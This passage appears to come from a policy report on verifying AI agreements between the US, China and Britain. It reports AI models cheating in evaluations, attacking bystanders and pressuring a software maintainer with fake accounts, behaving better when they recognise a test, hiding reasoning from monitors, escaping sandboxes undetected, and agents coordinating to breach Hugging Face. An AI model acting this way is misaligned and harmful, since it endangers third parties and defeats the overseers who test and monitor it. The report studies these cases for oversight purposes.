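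Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. AISI has detected attempts to cheat in its capability evaluations and warns that its monitor may have missed others. In one case, testers had accidentally made a cyber task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Testers therefore have to read the records of each run as well as the scores.

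Misbehaviour is harder to measure than ability because it may be rare. Suppose a model attacks a bystander in one run out of 1,000. A tester who runs it 43 times, as AISI did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, would see no attacks 96% of the time. About 3,000 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one, provided the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

### Joint tests without China

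State institutes from Britain, the US, Singapore and other countries began testing models together in November 2024, starting with Meta's Llama 3.1. They learned how much small differences in set-up can change scores. A second exercise, in ten languages including Mandarin, found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. In 2025 the institutes tested models working as agents. Britain led the tests of cyber skills, where results depended on settings such as the number of attempts allowed.

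Two honest institutes can test the same model and get different results if they use different tools, time limits, numbers of attempts or scoring methods. An agreement that required testing would have to specify all four. Otherwise each government could choose settings that let its own companies' models pass.

China takes no part in these exercises, though its association of laboratories could run the same tests. Other countries' institutes test Chinese open-weight models. In September 2025 the American institute, CAISI, reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. The Chinese government has little reason to accept a rival's finding, but Chinese engineers could repeat the test if they had the full procedure.

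Governments can share procedures more easily than results. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges. They will send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). China will not see those reports. Besides rivalry, governments have a safety reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would help a terrorist.

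### Whether the tested model is the one in use

To check that a released model is the one the institute tested, an inspector can hash the weights at the time of testing and compare the result with the hash of the released model. Anyone can hash the released weights of an open-weight model. For a closed model, the inspector would need recomputation or a signed report from the chip.

Two products built on the same weights can still behave differently, because a product also includes standing instructions to the model, filters, and the tools it may use. Developers can change any of these without changing the weights. Otto (2026) reports in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* that OpenAI found its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. An inspector who tested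 only the product might approve weights that are dangerous in another set-up. Inspectors should test both the bare model and the product, and developers should log later changes so that inspectors can ask for a new test after a large change.

A rule about released models would also not have covered the model that did most of the damage in OpenAI's worst incident, the July 2026 breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It was an internal research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. OpenAI now plans to run its own safety tests on models it does not release, but outsiders cannot confirm that it tests all of them.

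### Models that recognise a test

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. During a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 had attacked uninvolved people. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. AISI found no real-world harm and has since stopped giving models internet access in such tests.

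Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A mistaken belief that everything was simulated is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and AISI (2026) counts failures of alignment among the causes.

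Newer Claude models attacked much less, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised an evaluation. Better training should make the models just as careful at work, but if they were careful because they recognised a test, they may behave worse outside one.

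AISI gave the same warning about its earlier tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model has written that it believes the situation is simulated. That is sensible, but a treaty would depend mostly on tests in which models behave well, and the advice doesn't make those results more trustworthy.

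Testers can make their tests harder for models to recognise by modelling them on records of real use. Four models from 2025 did little better than chance at telling such tests from genuine coding work. However, developers now use models to help build the tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American research institute IAPS, warns that a misaligned model could sabotage the tools meant to examine it.

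### Monitoring is getting harder

If tests before release are unreliable, developers have to monitor their models in use. They commonly use a second model to review a model's actions and the reasoning it writes out before acting. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how this oversight might degrade.

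Measurements were available by December. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported the main figures the next morning in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

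Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any earlier model in the tests solved this way would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

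AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. The monitor could see only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

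Developers report similar findings. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they were told about a monitor. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Governments could agree on a minimum level of monitorability and have inspectors repeat the same tests on each new model. IAPS wants developers to preserve readable reasoning, and warns that competition may push them towards designs without it. If such designs prove more capable, neither the US nor China will want to be the only one to give them up.

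### What the incident channel lacks

When tests and monitors fail, other governments have to rely on incident reports. The US-China incident channel has two precedents. In September 1971 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents that might start a war. A 1986 convention, adopted after Chernobyl, covers the reporting of radioactive releases that cross borders. The US, China and Britain have all joined it.

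| | US-Soviet agreement, 1971 | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | US-China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | An unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation; unidentified objects on warning systems, or interference with those systems | An accident whose release could matter for radiological safety in another country | Not defined |
| When | Immediately, if it could create a risk of nuclear war | "Forthwith" | Not defined |
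| Contents | Mostly left open | Time, place, likely cause, weather, expected spread and more | Not defined |
| Questions from the other side | Allowed | Allowed, and the government must answer promptly | No published rule |
| Legal duty | Yes | Yes | No |

The 1971 agreement suited both governments because a country that has had an accident with a nuclear weapon badly wants its rival to know that it was an accident. The same would be true if an AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese military network. But a government gains nothing from reporting an embarrassing failure that nobody else has noticed. Governments have a reason to report nuclear accidents under the 1986 convention because fallout sets off monitors in neighbouring countries, so an accident seldom stays secret for long, whereas a rogue AI agent leaves traces only on the systems it touches.

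Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, rejects the Cold War model because nuclear weapons belong to a handful of states, sit in known places and are controlled through a chain of command, which is not true of most AI systems. Yang also notes that, by several accounts, the US-China channel is for now only an open line between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff.

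Disease reporting offers a useful rule. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak might be an international emergency. The organisation can also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them within 24 hours. At the start of 2020 it asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan that it had learned of from public sources. China took two days to reply and did not give a full account, but the request put its answer on record.

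### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach

A reporting rule would have to deal with incidents like the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave in August, and Otto summarises the company's later technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents left each other messages on an internal software service, then used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team saw the messages and blocked internet access |
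| 26–27 June | Agents took control of the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but OpenAI let the run continue |
| 4 July | The service failed | OpenAI took it offline and told its maker about the flaw |
| 8–19 July | Agents found a new way to exchange messages, then broke into more of OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face | OpenAI identified the attack on its own systems on 19 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it | The public, but not whose agents they were |
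| 20 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials | Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible |

By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident, according to Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. The FBI declined to comment, Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

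Bessent's proposal covered AI incidents that could affect national security. Whether the breach would have qualified depends on who interprets that phrase. The victim was a private company, and the published accounts describe stolen credentials and a poisoned dataset but no damage to a government. But people in many countries download models from Hugging Face, and an intruder with that much access might have tampered with them. OpenAI itself called the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

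A rule based on what the agents did would be easier to apply than one based on national security. The table assumes a 72-hour deadline, as GCSP's commentary suggests.

| What a government must report | Would the breach have counted? | When the report would have been due |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to another government's systems | No, on the published evidence | Never |
| Uncontrolled agents breaking into an outside organisation | Yes | 23 July, three days after OpenAI understood |
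| Agents taking over a developer's internal systems | Yes | 30 June, counting from the alert |
| Agents reaching the internet without permission | Yes | Around the end of May |

The last rule would have given a warning more than a month before the attack, but it would also produce a great many reports. After finding break-ins by its own models, Anthropic searched 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access. The first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. A closer review of those found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Companies would have too many raw alerts to report them all, so they would need time to investigate before any report was due. The rule on break-ins at outside organisations is probably the best place to start, because the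 event is clear and the victim can confirm it.

A clearer national security case followed on 25 September, the day the White House announced the channel. OpenAI disclosed that its advanced models may have targeted government websites, according to DiMolfetta (2026).

### Noticing that the other side is silent

If Beijing had used the channel on 16 July to ask whether the agents attacking Hugging Face were American, Washington could have asked OpenAI. OpenAI would honestly have replied that it didn't know of any connection. That same day, it asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was among those affected. The US government would then have passed on a false answer in good faith.

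So a government that reports no incidents may be hiding one, or nobody may have found it yet. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that one of its models had broken into an outside system in January. The company had missed the case in an earlier search and found it only while preparing records for METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. An agreement would therefore have to require companies to search for incidents. Khalid notes that Anthropic itself caught a Chinese-linked spying campaign that used Claude. Khalid therefore wants rules on what developers must detect, log and report, and thinks they will work only if both governments write them.

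The best outside evidence comes from victims. Each government could ask its own companies and agencies to report attacks by unidentified agents, set up decoy servers to attract such attacks, and compare the findings with the other side's reports. Suppose Washington reports 30 incidents in a year, and Beijing independently learns of ten American incidents. If six of those ten are among the 30, Washington is reporting about 60% of incidents. The true total is then about 50 (30 ÷ 0.6), so Washington has left out about 20.

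That estimate would probably be too low. Incidents with outside victims are easier for Beijing to discover and harder for Washington to conceal, so the two lists will overlap more than they would by chance. An incident that never leaves a laboratory would appear on neither list unless the company reported it. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a method, borrowed from intelligence agencies, of choosing warning signs in advance and watching for them. They presented it in China in April as a way to detect a loss of control early. A government could use it to decide when to ask questions, but would need other means to answer them.

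Independent investigators can find out more if the company gives them access. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the breach, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

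This is a small precedent for inspection, and OpenAI agreed to it only after the breach was public. US Senator Josh Hawley later complained that the investigators had "limited visibility" and accused OpenAI of withholding important details (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Fifteen state attorneys general had already told the company to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Any agreement should include a duty to preserve records, because an inspector who arrives a month after an incident can do little without them.

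Nobody has published a comparable case from a Chinese laboratory. Chinese models may have caused fewer incidents, or Chinese companies and officials may not have disclosed them. The US government cannot tell which through the current channel.

### Why software cannot prove that a human will decide

The Lima and Shenzhen promises concern who will make a decision in a future crisis. Inspectors who could read all the software in an armed drone would find the code that waits for an operator's approval. They would quite possibly also find a setting that lets the drone attack without approval, since enemies jam radio links. An officer could change that setting as soon as the inspectors left. If the army had removed the setting, an ordinary software update could put it back.

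Reading the software also wouldn't reveal most of what matters, such as what orders the operator has received, how long they have to think, and what happens to an officer who refuses to approve a strike. Neither army would let a rival read the code, because the rival could learn how to defeat the weapon.

Governments have long hidden this kind of arrangement. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president, and the documents became public only in 1998. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, let a small crew in a bunker order retaliation if the leadership was dead. Western readers learned of it in 1993.

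### Partial checks on military use

Exchanging doctrine is the easiest measure. The US has had a public directive since 2012 that requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". China could publish an equivalent, and officers from both countries could then ask each other how their rules apply to particular cases. "Appropriate" allows almost anything, but specific answers would show whether the two militaries mean the same thing by human involvement. They would not prove that either military follows its written rules.

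In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) is wary of rushing into substantive military talks. Sun would rather build on the nuclear understanding, perhaps by extending it to other strategic weapons, and let scholars and retired officers work on the details unofficially first. This would be slower, but retired officers can discuss a hypothetical crisis without committing their governments.

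Observing military exercises would show more. In 1986, 35 states, including the US and the Soviet Union, agreed in Stockholm to announce large exercises in advance and to invite observers to the largest. Observers could also watch a command post handle a simulated attack in which the software recommends some false targets. If the officers approve 19 out of 20 false targets, they have little control over the targeting even though they are involved in it. The host might refuse, because observers would also learn how fast it reacts, and if it agreed, it would choose its best officers. A good result would show that an army can keep people in charge, but not that it would do so in a war.

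A decision log would record what the software recommended, what the officer saw and when the officer approved the recommendation. An army could give its rival a hash of each day's log and keep the contents secret, then open the relevant entries after an accident. An officer who approved 600 targets in a ten-hour shift averaged one a minute, but if the log shows that most approvals took two seconds, the officer was probably not checking the targets. An army could leave some weapons out of the log or refuse to open it, so the log works best after an unintended clash, when the side responsible wants to prove that nobody ordered the attack.

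Limits on delegated launch authority matter most for nuclear weapons. A government could promise never to give software the authority to launch, and back this up with a physical step that only people can take. China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so crews would have had to bring them together before a launch. The Pentagon thinks China is now preparing part of its force to fire faster. Britain and the US could not keep warheads and missiles apart on submarines that carry armed missiles at sea. British prime ministers leave each submarine a handwritten letter with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. A ban on all delegation would rule out those letters, so the limit should apply to software rather than human commanders.

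### Whistleblowers and interviews

People who work with AI models and weapons are the most likely to know about a hidden model, an unreported accident or an unofficial setting on a weapon. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could promise not to punish anyone who reports a breach.

Interviews can go wrong, as they did in Iraq. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private, and even outside the country. Most scientists would not talk without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. They had good reason to fear their own government, but their refusal, like Iraq's other obstruction, could look like a sign of hidden weapons.

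Whistleblowers are easier to rely on in the US than in China or Britain. The US has a free press and competing companies, and California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Researchers already speak out, as Jacob Coxon did on leaving Anthropic. But Coxon accused the companies of general recklessness, and a treaty inspector would need evidence of a specific breach. People who work on classified projects also have much less protection, because US secrecy law does not let them argue in court that a disclosure was in the public interest.

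Since 1998, British law has protected employees who report serious wrongdoing, but this protection excludes the intelligence services, and official secrets law has no public-interest defence. AISI's staff might be Britain's most useful witnesses because they see unreleased American models. But if they reported what they saw to a foreign government, American companies would probably stop giving the institute access.

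Relying on whistleblowers is hardest to justify in China. The state controls the press, and since 2023 its counter-espionage law has covered any documents or data that bear on national security, which could easily include a laboratory's records. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. Beijing had the reprimand withdrawn after he died. China does pay people who report industrial safety hazards to its own authorities, so it might accept a confidential line for AI staff to report to a Chinese regulator. But Washington would learn of a report only if Beijing passed it on.

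An agreement that relied heavily on whistleblowers would therefore check the US more closely than China. American negotiators would object to that, and Chinese negotiators would suspect the CIA of using interviews to recruit spies. Some accusations would also be false, made by angry former employees or foreign agents. It would be safest to treat a tip as a reason to inspect particular records or chips, which could then confirm or refute it.

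Inspectors could make interviews safer for staff by questioning everyone on a randomly chosen shift for the same length of time, so that a manager can't tell who revealed something. This would work reasonably well in an American or British laboratory, but in a Chinese one the state could still prepare everyone on the shift beforehand. Inspectors should therefore compare the answers with the site's records and not rely on either alone.
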